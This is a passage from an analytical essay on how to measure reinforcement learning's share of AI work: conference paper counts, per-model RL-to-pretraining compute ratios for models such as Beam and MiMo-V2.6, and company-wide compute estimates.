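The overall RL figure also combines subfields with different trends. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared papers from 2019–2021 with papers from 2022–2024 and listed offline RL, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past actions, among the five fastest-declining topics. Khanbayov and Kurban found that offline RL kept growing after 2022 and peaked at 1.6 times its 2022 level. The studies gave opposite impressions of the same subfield because they used different papers, periods and labels.

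The method matters even more for individual conferences. The next table adds keyword counts from Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* and *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, and a count of primary areas from *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, which a forum user called root posted in October 2025.

| Conference | How RL papers were identified | RL papers | All papers | RL share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
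| NeurIPS 2025 | Extracted keywords, with subtopics | 505 | 5,286 | 9.6% | Khanbayov and Kurban |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Exact author keyword | 277 | 5,526 | 5.0% | Paper Copilot |
| ICLR 2025 | Extracted keywords, with subtopics | 326 | 3,703 | 8.8% | Khanbayov and Kurban |
| ICML 2025 | Exact author keyword | 127 | 3,422 | 3.7% | Paper Copilot |
| ICLR 2026 | Exact author keyword | 1,200 | 19,814 | 6.1% | Paper Copilot |
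| ICLR 2026 | Authors' primary area | 1,291 | 19,658 | 6.6% | root |

RL's share at NeurIPS 2025 nearly doubles when one counts the whole family of topics instead of the exact keyword. The exact-keyword figures are lower bounds because they omit papers that use only "RL", "GRPO" or "deep reinforcement learning". The ICLR 2026 rows count submissions, while the 2025 rows count mostly or only accepted papers, so the rise from 3.7% at ICML to 6.1% at ICLR does not establish growth over time.

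Small disagreements about the total matter much less. The official fact sheet (ICLR, 2026) lists 19,525 submissions, slightly fewer than either figure in the table. Using that total would raise the primary-area share by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The best comparison over time uses the primary area that authors choose for their ICLR papers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) lists 654 RL papers at ICLR 2024. Paper Copilot puts submissions that year at 7,304, so RL's share was about 9%. By ICLR 2026 the number of RL papers had almost doubled, to 1,291, but RL's share had fallen to 6.6%. In 2026 RL ranked sixth among the areas, and foundation models, which include large language models, ranked first with 20%.

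The fall needs explaining because it happened in the two years when RL became central to building language models. Growth in other subjects explains part of it, and I suspect RL papers also moved to other areas.

 

More than 70% of ICLR 2026 submissions in RL, alignment and safety also involved language models, according to root, and such papers could reasonably have gone in the foundation-model area instead. ICLR had also changed its list of areas since 2024. RL also rose among the trending papers that Du and colleagues studied, which could each carry several labels. It became the most common topic by mid-2025 and appeared on 9.5% of papers over the whole three years. That sample is biased too, because it contains only the 2–3% of arXiv papers that users of the AI platform Hugging Face had singled out as notable.

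### A forecast from 2019

Journalists were using paper counts to predict the future of AI before Metaculus asked its questions. For the MIT Technology Review article *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, Hao (2019) searched every abstract in arXiv's artificial-intelligence section up to November 2018. Hao found that machine learning had replaced systems of hand-written rules by the early 2000s, that neural networks had taken over in the 2010s, and that RL had risen quickly as a share of machine-learning papers in the last few years of the data. Hao traced the rise of RL to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system.

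The article also suggested that the era of deep learning, meaning the use of large neural networks, might soon end. Its evidence was mainly historical. In Hao's account, a different technique had led the field in each decade: neural networks in the 1960s, then symbolic methods, knowledge-based systems, Bayesian networks and support vector machines, and neural networks again in the 2010s. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Hao that the 2020s should follow the same pattern.

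Deep learning wasn't replaced. Language models, which are large neural networks, became the biggest topic in the field, while RL's share at the five conferences barely changed between 2017 and 2025. When RL did become central to AI companies, they used it to train those same networks. AlphaGo had already combined RL with neural networks. A chart of competing keywords can't show such combinations, because it treats all techniques as rivals. The historical argument was also weak, since it rested on six decades and neural networks had already come back once.

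The sample also had limits, some of which Hao acknowledged. It covered only part of the research done each year, and only one arXiv section. That could leave out many papers, since the separate sections for machine learning and computer vision together held nearly 64% of AI-related papers on arXiv in 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested more systematically whether rising topics keep rising. They wrote a rule to predict which topics would soon grow rapidly, based on how new a topic was, how fast it was growing, how many conferences it had reached and how large it already was. They set the thresholds using data up to 2021 and applied the rule to 223 topics in 2022. It flagged 71 of them, and 19 of those at least tripled by 2025. Offline RL was one of the 52 that didn't. The rule's hit rate was only 27%, but that was twice the base rate of 13.5%,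 so recent growth helps somewhat in predicting further growth.

### Papers follow the companies

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1. Outside researchers had more to build on once DeepSeek described its method, four months after o1's release. Du and colleagues found that GRPO and RLVR quickly replaced RLHF, which had featured in about a quarter of trending RL papers in mid-2024. RL became the top trending topic around nine months after o1's release. ICLR received its 2026 submissions about a year after the release and held the conference in April 2026, about 19 months after. The full delay between OpenAI's work and these publications was longer, because OpenAI had been working on o1 for some time before releasing it.

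Paper counts also give every paper the same weight, so Song and colleagues' experiment with a 124-million-parameter model counts as much as the report on DeepSeek-V4. A company that spends heavily on RL but publishes nothing adds nothing to the count. If the leading companies became more secretive and increased their RL compute, RL's share of papers could fall even as its share of compute rose.

Monthly figures are also volatile. In Du and colleagues' data, the typical topic took eight months to reach its highest share and then lost half of it within one month. They placed RL near its peak in early 2026. It is therefore much easier for RL to exceed a given share in at least one month than to exceed it on average over a full year, so the answer to a forecasting question can depend on which measure it uses.

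Widespread use can even make a method less visible in publication data. Almost every large language model uses the transformer, a type of neural network, yet Khanbayov and Kurban found that "transformer" as a separate topic had grown only modestly and was losing ground to other topics. Authors have little reason to list a method as a keyword once everyone uses it. If RL becomes a routine part of training, its share of keywords may level off or fall for the same reason.

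RL will probably stay well below half of papers at the general machine-learning conferences for the next few years. At ICLR 2026, the share of papers with RL as their primary area would have needed to be more than seven times larger to reach a majority, and about three times larger to match foundation models. A sudden change in that share would more likely come from new categories or labels than from a change in how companies train their models. Papers trail company work by a year or more, so disclosures about compute predict paper counts better than paper counts predict compute.

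## Measuring by compute, one model at a time

Companies rarely disclose how much compute each stage of training took, but a few have published enough to work out a model's RL ratio (RL compute divided by pretraining compute). The known ratios run from less than 0.0001 to about 4. They vary partly because developers run different amounts of RL and partly because of the unit used to measure compute. Reflection AI's Beam, released in October 2026, is well past the crossover in GPU-hours but probably short of it in FLOP.

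### What each stage costs in FLOP

When a language model processes a token, each of its parameters (the weights) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training on the token costs about 6 FLOP per parameter, because the algorithm then has to work backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, and that takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of text,

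pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. For these models, N includes only the parameters that are active for a given token. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and its pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

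Beam's running time provides a check on the first figure. Reflection AI used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, and each chip can perform at most 2,250 trillion operations a second. The training arithmetic averaged 18% of that maximum while the job ran, and 77% of the time went into steps that the final model kept. Multiplying these numbers gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within 10% of the first figure.

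RL adds the cost of generating and grading rollouts. Let G be the number of tokens the model processes while producing rollouts, T the number it trains on, and J the number processed by a grading model with M parameters. Then

RL FLOP ≈ 2 × N × G + 6 × N × T + 2 × M × J

In the simplest case, the model generates each token once and trains on it once, and the grader is a unit test that needs almost no AI-chip time. RL then uses 8N FLOP per token, so it matches pretraining compute when the rollouts contain three-quarters as many tokens as the pretraining text. For Beam, that would be about 18 trillion tokens.

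G is usually larger than T, partly because developers throw some rollouts away. Reflection AI discards rollouts that miss a deadline, and Xiaomi drops groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. An agent also reads files and the output of its commands. When the weights change mid-rollout, Beam's system recomputes the earlier text at the next turn. More than 94% of Beam's input came from a cache, yet for much of the run the model processed more new input than it generated output.

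The formulas also leave out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention uses more compute per token as the text gets longer. Reflection AI puts it at about 2% of Beam's pretraining FLOP. For a rollout of 100,000 tokens, a rough calculation from Beam's published architecture suggests that attention would add about a quarter to the compute the formulas give, so they are less accurate for long agent tasks than for pretraining.

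### GPU-hours and dollars

GPU-hours are easy to calculate by multiplying the number of chips by the running time. But they overstate RL's share of the arithmetic, because a chip generating text during RL has to read the model's active weights from memory to produce the next token, and it does little arithmetic with each weight. In training, the whole text already exists, so the chip can process many tokens at once. Reflection AI notes that generating text with a large mixture-of-experts model leaves most of the chip's computing capacity idle.

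Xiaomi's cost figures give some idea of the size of this effect. *MiMo-V2.6*, its October 2026 report on two models called Pro and Flash, divides the RL cost of Pro into 43.8% for rollouts, 43.5% for training and 12.7% for the grader. By the formula above, generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, yet rollouts cost slightly more than training. A dollar spent on rollouts therefore bought about a third as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on training, or somewhat more after allowing for discarded rollouts and repeated reading.

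Uneven task lengths can also waste chip time. Beam's median agent rollout took about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour, and about one training step in five included at least one rollout that took more than six hours. If the whole system had waited for the slowest rollout, most chips would have sat idle for long periods. Reflection AI avoided this by training on finished rollouts while others continued, which made some of the training data slightly out of date.

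Dollars also cover equipment other than AI chips. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection AI's computing fleet for practice environments peaked at 883,006 virtual processors across 23 clusters. That is about 84 for each AI chip in the RL run, although the fleet also served evaluations and experiments. The drawback of dollars is that prices vary, and a company that owns its chips may calculate their cost differently from one that rents them.

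Epoch AI, a research group, converts FLOP into dollars using DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have cost around $6 million at a typical rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That is about $2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, but the rate applies only to work that keeps chips as busy as this pretraining did.

### The small ratios of early reasoning models

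DeepSeek-R1 used 0.14 million GPU-hours for RL, about 5% of the 2.66 million used for pretraining, according to Lambert, who took the figures from DeepSeek's papers. An earlier outside estimate, by Ege Erdil in Epoch AI's newsletter, was 20%.

Erdil's calculation assumed that R1's RL required about 2 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a fifth of V3's pretraining. The token count was probably much too high. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run had 5.3 million rollouts. Even if every one had reached the later limit of 65,536 tokens, they would have totaled only 0.35 trillion. To bring the total to 2 trillion, R1's own RL stages would have had to use several times as many tokens as R1-Zero's.

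The two estimates also use different units, but converting them to the same unit makes the disagreement larger. Chips do less arithmetic per hour during RL than during pretraining, so 5% of pretraining's GPU-hours means less than 5% of its FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour, R1's RL would have cost about $0.3 million, while Erdil's estimate was about $1 million.

Nvidia used almost exactly as many GPU-hours for the RL stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 140,000 on a similar chip, but the RL ratio was only about 0.4%. The difference comes almost entirely from pretraining compute. Nvidia started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 13 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. Epoch AI put the RL at around 10²³ FLOP by assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their maximum speed. That rate is normal for large training runs but probably too high for the text generation in RL,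 so the true ratio may be lower.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had a far smaller RL stage. It lasted 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, or about 46,000 rollouts. If the average rollout was 10,000 tokens long, as Epoch AI read off a graph, the model generated 460 million tokens. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 5 × 10¹⁹ including generation, which Epoch AI left out. Either way, the ratio is below 0.01%.

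The Nvidia and Microsoft figures leave out much of the RL behind these models' abilities. Before their own RL, both models learned by SFT from the outputs of other reasoning models, Nvidia's from DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's from OpenAI's o3-mini.

### MiMo-V2.6, where RL was the smaller cost

Xiaomi's report calls RL "the central training paradigm" for large models. It also gives the cost of RL in dollars, which few developers do: $2.6 million for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. It doesn't price the pretraining, but we can estimate that from the number of active parameters and tokens. For Pro,

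6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At Epoch AI's conversion rate, this pretraining would cost about $15 million, so the RL ratio in dollars is about 0.17. Flash has 15 billion active parameters and trained on 48 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would cost about $9 million, so its ratio is about 0.10. The pretraining costs and both ratios are the author's estimates.

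The ratio for Pro could easily be off by a factor of two, since Xiaomi may have paid more or less than $2 per GPU-hour and may have used its chips more or less efficiently than DeepSeek did. But RL would have cost as much as pretraining only if pretraining cost just over a sixth of the estimate, so RL probably cost less, even though Xiaomi describes it as central.

Xiaomi's description may still be reasonable if "central" refers to gains in ability. During RL, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. A training stage that uses little compute can produce large gains, especially when it starts from a model pretrained with a lot of compute.

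RL's share is even smaller when measured in FLOP. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, or about 25,000 rollouts containing 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, one step takes roughly 10²¹ FLOP. *MiMo-V2.6* includes a timeline of 30 steps, which would total about 0.4% to 0.5% of pretraining FLOP. Matching pretraining would take 6,000 to 8,000 steps.

The timeline may cover only part of the run. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, the arithmetic in those 30 steps would cost less than $100,000, while Xiaomi reports $2.6 million. Idle chips, long texts and the grader explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. If each dollar had bought as much arithmetic in RL as in pretraining, the FLOP ratio would have equalled the dollar ratio of 0.17. The true FLOP ratio is probably between 0.004 and 0.17. Narrowing that range would require knowing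 the step count, which is uncertain.

### Beam, where the unit decides the answer

Lambert estimates that Beam's RL took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, from 10,500 chips running for four weeks, and that pretraining took at most 4.1 million. The pretraining figure is an upper limit because the source said only that this stage lasted under four weeks. By these estimates, RL used at least 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining. The technical report's figure of 21.9 days for pretraining lowers that stage to 3.2 million GPU-hours and raises the ratio to 2.2.

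The rollout counts are one reason to treat the ratio with caution. In its summary, Reflection AI reports over 100 million rollouts for the RL run, but it later gives just over 80 million for the main jobs. The rest came from trial runs and the on-policy distillation that merged two specialist models into Beam. If that extra work used a fifth of the 7.1 million GPU-hours, the ratio would fall to about 1.75.

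Other omissions would push the ratio up. The 7.1 million GPU-hours cover only the specialist in reasoning and agent tasks, and the alignment specialist had its own RL. Grading probably isn't included either, because the judge model ran as a separate service and the chips assigned to training and generation already add up to about 10,500. Beam is past the crossover in GPU-hours on any of these readings.

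Converting the ratio to FLOP changes the result. With the same balance between rollouts and training as in Xiaomi's costs, the ratio would fall by about a third and stay above 1. But Beam's RL used a much larger share of its chips for generation, with 3.9 to 5.4 generating chips for every training chip. At the largest size, 1,920 chips trained the model and 8,576 generated rollouts.

Over four weeks, 1,920 chips provide 1.3 million GPU-hours, or 0.40 times the pretraining total. If those chips had run as fast as in pretraining, the weight updates would have taken 0.40 times as many FLOP as pretraining did. They probably ran slower, because training on long texts is less efficient. In mid-training, Beam's chips ran at 13.7% of their maximum speed with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and at 7.7% with texts of up to 512,000, compared with 18% in pretraining.

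The next table combines these figures with two assumptions about generation. All the entries are the author's estimates.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of training chips, relative to pretraining | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Weight updates, as a multiple of pretraining FLOP | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Tokens processed in generation per token trained on | 2 | 3 |
| Generation, as a multiple of pretraining FLOP | 0.11 | 0.40 |
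| **RL ratio in FLOP** | **0.3** | **0.8** |

The low case assumes RL training was as slow as mid-training on the longest texts. The high case assumes it was as fast as pretraining, and that the model processed three tokens during generation for each token it trained on. Even at that training speed, the ratio would reach 1 only if the model processed 4.5 tokens during generation for each token it trained on. The estimates exclude the grader, and they would be too high if the training chips often waited for rollouts.

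They also imply plausible rollout lengths. The weight updates in the two cases correspond to between 4 and 9.5 trillion tokens, or about 50,000 to 120,000 tokens for each of the 80 million rollouts. Xiaomi's rollouts averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. Beam's developers therefore probably used more than twice as much chip time for RL as for pretraining, but did less arithmetic in RL.

### Two more claims to have passed the crossover

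Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training this coding model took more compute than pretraining its base model. This is the most direct claim of a crossover, but also one of the vaguest, because the announcement doesn't name the base model or describe how Cursor measured compute. Post-training can include SFT as well as RL, so if it took only slightly more compute than pretraining, the RL ratio could still be below 1.

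RL probably made up most of it, though, because Cursor says it scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. If this means 20 times as much RL compute, and if Composer 1.5's ratio was just above 1, then Composer 1's ratio was around 5%, close to DeepSeek-R1's.

Inkling 2 Small, a model with 594 billion parameters (17 billion active), has the highest ratio. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the model's improvement to changes throughout training, including more efficient pretraining and "a large, unified RL run". Lambert puts the RL at 2,048 chips for 9 days, or about 0.44 million GPU-hours. Pretraining took under 3 days, but Thinking Machines did not report how many chips it used. Lambert assumed about 1,500, which gives 0.11 million GPU-hours and a ratio of about 4.

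The ratio depends heavily on that assumption. With 3,000 pretraining chips it would be about 2, and with 6,144, the number Reflection AI used for Beam, it would be about 1. The assumed 1,500 may be too low, because at the rate of arithmetic per chip in Beam's pretraining, 0.11 million GPU-hours would be enough for only about 1.1 trillion tokens, less than a twentieth of Beam's total. More efficient training could explain part of the difference, and the chips may have been a different type. Still, Inkling 2 Small is weaker evidence of a high ratio than Beam, for which both chip counts are known.

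The table lists the ratios by unit, since a ratio in GPU-hours and one in FLOP are not directly comparable.

| Model | Pretraining | RL | RL ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPU-hours** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | 0.05 | Lambert, from DeepSeek's figures |
| Beam | 3.2 million | 7.1 million | 2.2 | Calculated from Reflection AI |
| Inkling 2 Small | about 0.11 million | 0.44 million | about 4 | Lambert; pretraining chip count assumed |
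| **FLOP** | | | | |
| Phi-4-reasoning | not given | 4 × 10¹⁹ | under 0.0001 | Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 4 × 10²⁵ | about 1.5 × 10²³ | 0.004 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1, earlier estimate | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³ | 0.2 | Erdil, via Epoch AI |
| Beam | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 to 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 to 0.8 | Author's estimate |
| **Dollars** | | | | |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | about $15 million | $2.6 million | about 0.17 | RL from *MiMo-V2.6*; pretraining is author's estimate |
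| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | about $9 million | $0.9 million | about 0.10 | As above |
| **Unit not stated** | | | | |
| Composer 1.5 | not given | not given | above 1 | Cursor; includes all post-training |

No model in the table has clearly passed the crossover in FLOP. Beam and Inkling 2 Small pass it in GPU-hours, and Composer 1.5 passes it in whatever unit Cursor used. These three came out later than the reasoning models with the smallest ratios, but the table doesn't show a steady rise, because MiMo-V2.6 came out in the same month as Beam and has a low ratio.

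### Which developers disclose

Most of these figures come from developers that publish their models' weights. None is for a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI's closest disclosure was a chart showing that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1. Epoch AI concludes that the chart almost certainly refers to RL, but forecasters can't turn the factor of ten into a ratio without a figure for o1. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that RL spending was still small for all companies, but gave no ratio. For these companies, forecasters have to rely on estimates of total compute, which combine many models and experiments.

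Companies are also more likely to volunteer striking numbers. Reflection AI presents Beam's run as one of the largest by any open lab, and Cursor mentions the crossover as evidence of how far it has scaled RL. A company whose RL used 30% as much compute as pretraining has less reason to announce it. A low cost can also be good publicity, as it was for DeepSeek, so the bias isn't always towards large numbers. Still, an announcement that doesn't mention RL compute is probably weak evidence that the ratio was unremarkable.

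The models with high ratios also took fairly little compute to pretrain. Beam and Inkling 2 Small have 23.4 and 17 billion active parameters, compared with 42 billion for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The same amount of RL gives a lower ratio when pretraining uses more compute, as Nvidia's model illustrates. A developer that pretrains a much larger model has to increase RL compute in proportion to pretraining compute to keep its ratio constant, and the leading companies may be in that position.

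### Whose pretraining counts

Dividing RL compute by pretraining compute is harder when one company builds on another's model. Cursor based Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If we count only the compute Cursor paid for, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is very large. That ratio would describe Cursor's budget but not how the model was made, since Composer 2.5 depends on Moonshot's pretraining as much as if Cursor had done it.

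For a single model, the better rule is to count all the pretraining behind it, no matter who did it, as Cursor's comparison for Composer 1.5 does. The same rule should apply to RL, so any RL already done on a borrowed model belongs in the numerator. Forecasters may have trouble finding either figure, especially when the developer doesn't name the model it borrowed. Cursor also did further next-token training on Kimi K2.5 before RL, which counts as mid-training and so belongs in neither figure.

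Sharing a base can also hide the total amount of RL. Suppose a company trains two models from the same base, and the RL for each takes 0.6 times as much compute as the pretraining did. Neither model passes the crossover, although the company has used 1.2 times as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Conversely, if a company pretrains five experimental models and releases only one, the released model may have a high ratio of RL to pretraining compute even though most of the company's compute went into pretraining.

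The ratio is easiest to interpret for a model that was not built on an existing base model or trained on a teacher model's outputs. One example is MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI (2026) says it trained from scratch without distillation from third-party models.

Cursor may soon show how much the choice of base model affects the RL ratio. Together with SpaceXAI, it is training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute. If much of that compute goes to pretraining, the new model could have a lower RL ratio than Composer 1.5 even if it is trained with far more RL. A forecaster who saw only the two ratios might conclude that Cursor had moved away from RL.

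## Measuring by a whole company's compute and spending

An RL ratio describes one finished model, but AI companies use most of their research compute on things they never release. They test ideas on small models, generate synthetic training data and abandon runs that go badly. They also use compute to serve customers. RL's share of a company's total compute may be much larger or smaller than its share of any single model's. Nearly all the available figures are outside estimates, and they depend heavily on how the estimator counts compute for experiments and for serving customers.

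### How little goes into released models

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how much of three companies' research and development (R&D) compute spending went into final training runs. A final run here means all the pretraining and post-training of a released model.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
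|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs by converting each released model's training FLOP to GPU-hours and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They matched each period's spending with models released a quarter later, since a company pays for a model's development before launching it. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

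MiniMax's share is the least certain because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's spending figure includes only fees to outside computing providers. All three shares are measured in dollars, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Still, the shares are so far below half that the main finding seems to hold.

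The study doesn't separate RL from pretraining, and if someone extended its method to do so, the result would depend on how fast they assumed chips run during RL. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15–35% of their maximum speed in pretraining. For RL, their main text gives 5–20% and their appendix gives 1–10%. At the geometric mean of each range, a FLOP of RL costs about 2.3 times as much as a FLOP of pretraining using the main text's figures, and about 7 times as much using the appendix's. If a model used equal FLOP for the two stages, RL would make up 70% of the combined cost in the first case and 88% in the second.

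A bigger difficulty is that we can infer little about the rest of the budget from a final run. Suppose a company spends 10% of its R&D compute on final runs, and two-thirds of that on RL. RL's share of its total R&D compute could be anywhere from about 7% to 97%, depending on how much of the remaining compute goes to RL experiments.

In August 2026, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, described a similar pattern at the leading labs in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He said a typical lab uses 50% of its compute for research, 10% for development (training actual models) and 40% for inference. That makes development a sixth of R&D, within the range that Denain and Wu found. He also said that pretraining Anthropic's Mythos took less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had several gigawatts. Such a run would use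 less than 2% of the annual compute of a company with 2 gigawatts all year.

### SemiAnalysis's estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI

The SemiAnalysis chart that Lambert reproduces is meant to cover all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute. Pretraining falls from 67% of the combined total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the fourth quarter of 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. If the chart is right, the two companies are far past the crossover, with nearly eight times as much compute in post-training and RL as in pretraining.

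The evidence behind the chart is hard to check. Lambert took the chart from the news site OfficeChai, and the caption doesn't give the unit of compute. "Later quarters are estimates" appears in the caption, but the first estimated quarter isn't marked. The last quarter must be at least partly a projection, because it had not ended when Lambert presented the chart in December 2026.

SemiAnalysis sells estimates of this kind in its *Tokenomics Model*, a spreadsheet for investors, companies and policy makers. The model starts from the number of chips each company has, calculates how many tokens those chips can produce, and compares the result with usage and revenue. It then divides hardware demand into inference and training. SemiAnalysis derives the training part from "architecture development and expected returns" rather than from measurements of the labs' own machines. The chart may come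 from this model, although the product description does not include a further split of training into pretraining and RL.

SemiAnalysis says a *Wall Street Journal* article confirmed its work on Anthropic's finances. That is some reason to trust its revenue figures, but it could be right about revenue and still be wrong about how a lab divides its training compute. Its clients also pay for views on where the industry is going, which may encourage it to make confident estimates from weak evidence.

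In June 2025 SemiAnalysis still described the labs' spending on RL as generally small, especially next to pretraining. If that was right, most of the rise to 55% came in the following six quarters, and the figures for those quarters are the most likely to be estimates.

Such a fast change is possible because a company that keeps reusing a base model can put nearly all its new training compute into RL. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models through post-training alone. But Kourabi and Patel also reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, which would give it a reason to increase pretraining.

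The chart doesn't describe the whole industry either. Kourabi and Patel estimated that post-training compute for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably under 5% of its pretraining compute at launch. They thought Google's effort on Gemini 3 was larger but still small compared with other labs'. For Alibaba's Qwen, they estimated around 5%.

Nor does a falling share mean that Anthropic and OpenAI do less pretraining than before. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. Patel expected its power capacity to grow from 2 gigawatts to more than 5 during 2026. Together these imply growth of at least 42-fold. If the chart's shares applied to OpenAI alone, its pretraining compute would have grown more than fourfold:

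42 × (7% / 67%) ≈ 4.4

Post-training compute would have grown about 460-fold.

### Where the experiments go

The chart's two training categories total 62% in late 2026, close to the 60% that Patel gives for research and development together. If the other 38% is mostly inference, the chart has no separate category for experiments, so they must fall under pretraining or post-training.

By Patel's figures, training released models takes only 10% of compute. Even if all of that training were RL, at least 45 of the 55 percentage points would be experiments and other research. Patel was giving round numbers for a typical lab, so the exact split is uncertain, but the figures would have to be far off for RL on released models to make up most of the 55%.

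Some of the research must be on RL itself. Epoch AI points out that scaling up post-training takes a lot of testing, which also uses compute. But Patel's examples of research are new architectures, data mixes and attention techniques, and researchers usually test those by pretraining small models. All such tests probably can't fit into the 7% for pretraining, which also has to cover the large pretraining runs. So either research at these companies is now overwhelmingly about post-training, or the post-training category includes experiments that have little to do with RL.

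The most consistent rule is to classify an experiment by what the computers are doing. A small pretraining run would count as pretraining even if it is meant to find a better starting point for RL, just as mid-training does not count as RL. Companies could apply this rule to their own job records, but outsiders can't.

### Leaving out customers

Serving customers takes a large part of these companies' compute. Someone forecasting demand for chips would include that compute in the total, while someone asking how companies make their models would leave it out.

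The table shows SemiAnalysis's shares recalculated for pretraining and post-training only. This assumes that everything else in the chart went to serving customers.

| | Early 2024, all compute | Early 2024, without customers | Late 2026, all compute | Late 2026, without customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 93% | 7% | 11% |
| Post-training and RL | 5% | 7% | 55% | 89% |
| Everything else | 28% | n/a | 38% | n/a |

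The choice matters most for whether RL has a majority. For RL to exceed half of all compute, it would have to make up more than 91% of the post-training category, which may also cover SFT and DPO. With customers left out, 56% would be enough. If the chart is roughly right, an RL majority is therefore doubtful with customers included and fairly likely without them. The ratio of post-training to pretraining is the same either way, so a question about the crossover avoids this problem.

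Other sources broadly support the size of the customer share. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, after devoting a larger share to R&D in 2024. The 2025 inference share is somewhat higher than in Patel's 60–40 split, but Epoch AI's figure covers an earlier year and only one company.

The boundary is less clear than the table suggests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Anthropic's or OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers. Patel counts Amazon's serving of Claude as Anthropic's compute, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls this debatable because the model's developer gets a smaller part of the revenue. Companies also use their own models internally, for example to write code. Internal use, serving customers and generating RL rollouts all involve the same kind of calculation, so a count by type of calculation would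 mix all three.

RL's share of total compute can also change even if training methods stay the same. Patel expects the labs to devote less of their compute to customers over time. Suppose RL takes a constant 80% of R&D compute. If customers' share of the total falls from 40% to 30%, RL's share rises from 48% to 56%, which is a majority.

### Contractors, environments and the price of a task

RL also requires people and software. In February 2026, Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

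The headline goes further than the quotation. Rane was describing Scale's work and didn't say whether "more than half" referred to projects, revenue or hours. A project can also involve RL but consist mostly of other work. Pretraining text comes mainly from the web, so a data contractor would see little of that stage even if pretraining used most of a lab's compute.

Several labs had also mostly stopped hiring Scale after Meta absorbed much of the company, which had taken in more than $1.4 billion in 2024, Kourabi and Patel report. If a contractor with 25 units of RL work and 75 units of other work loses more than 50 units of the other work, RL becomes the majority without any new RL projects. Rane's statement doesn't show that this happened at Scale. The shift toward RL does fit the growth of companies that sell RL environments. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 of them.

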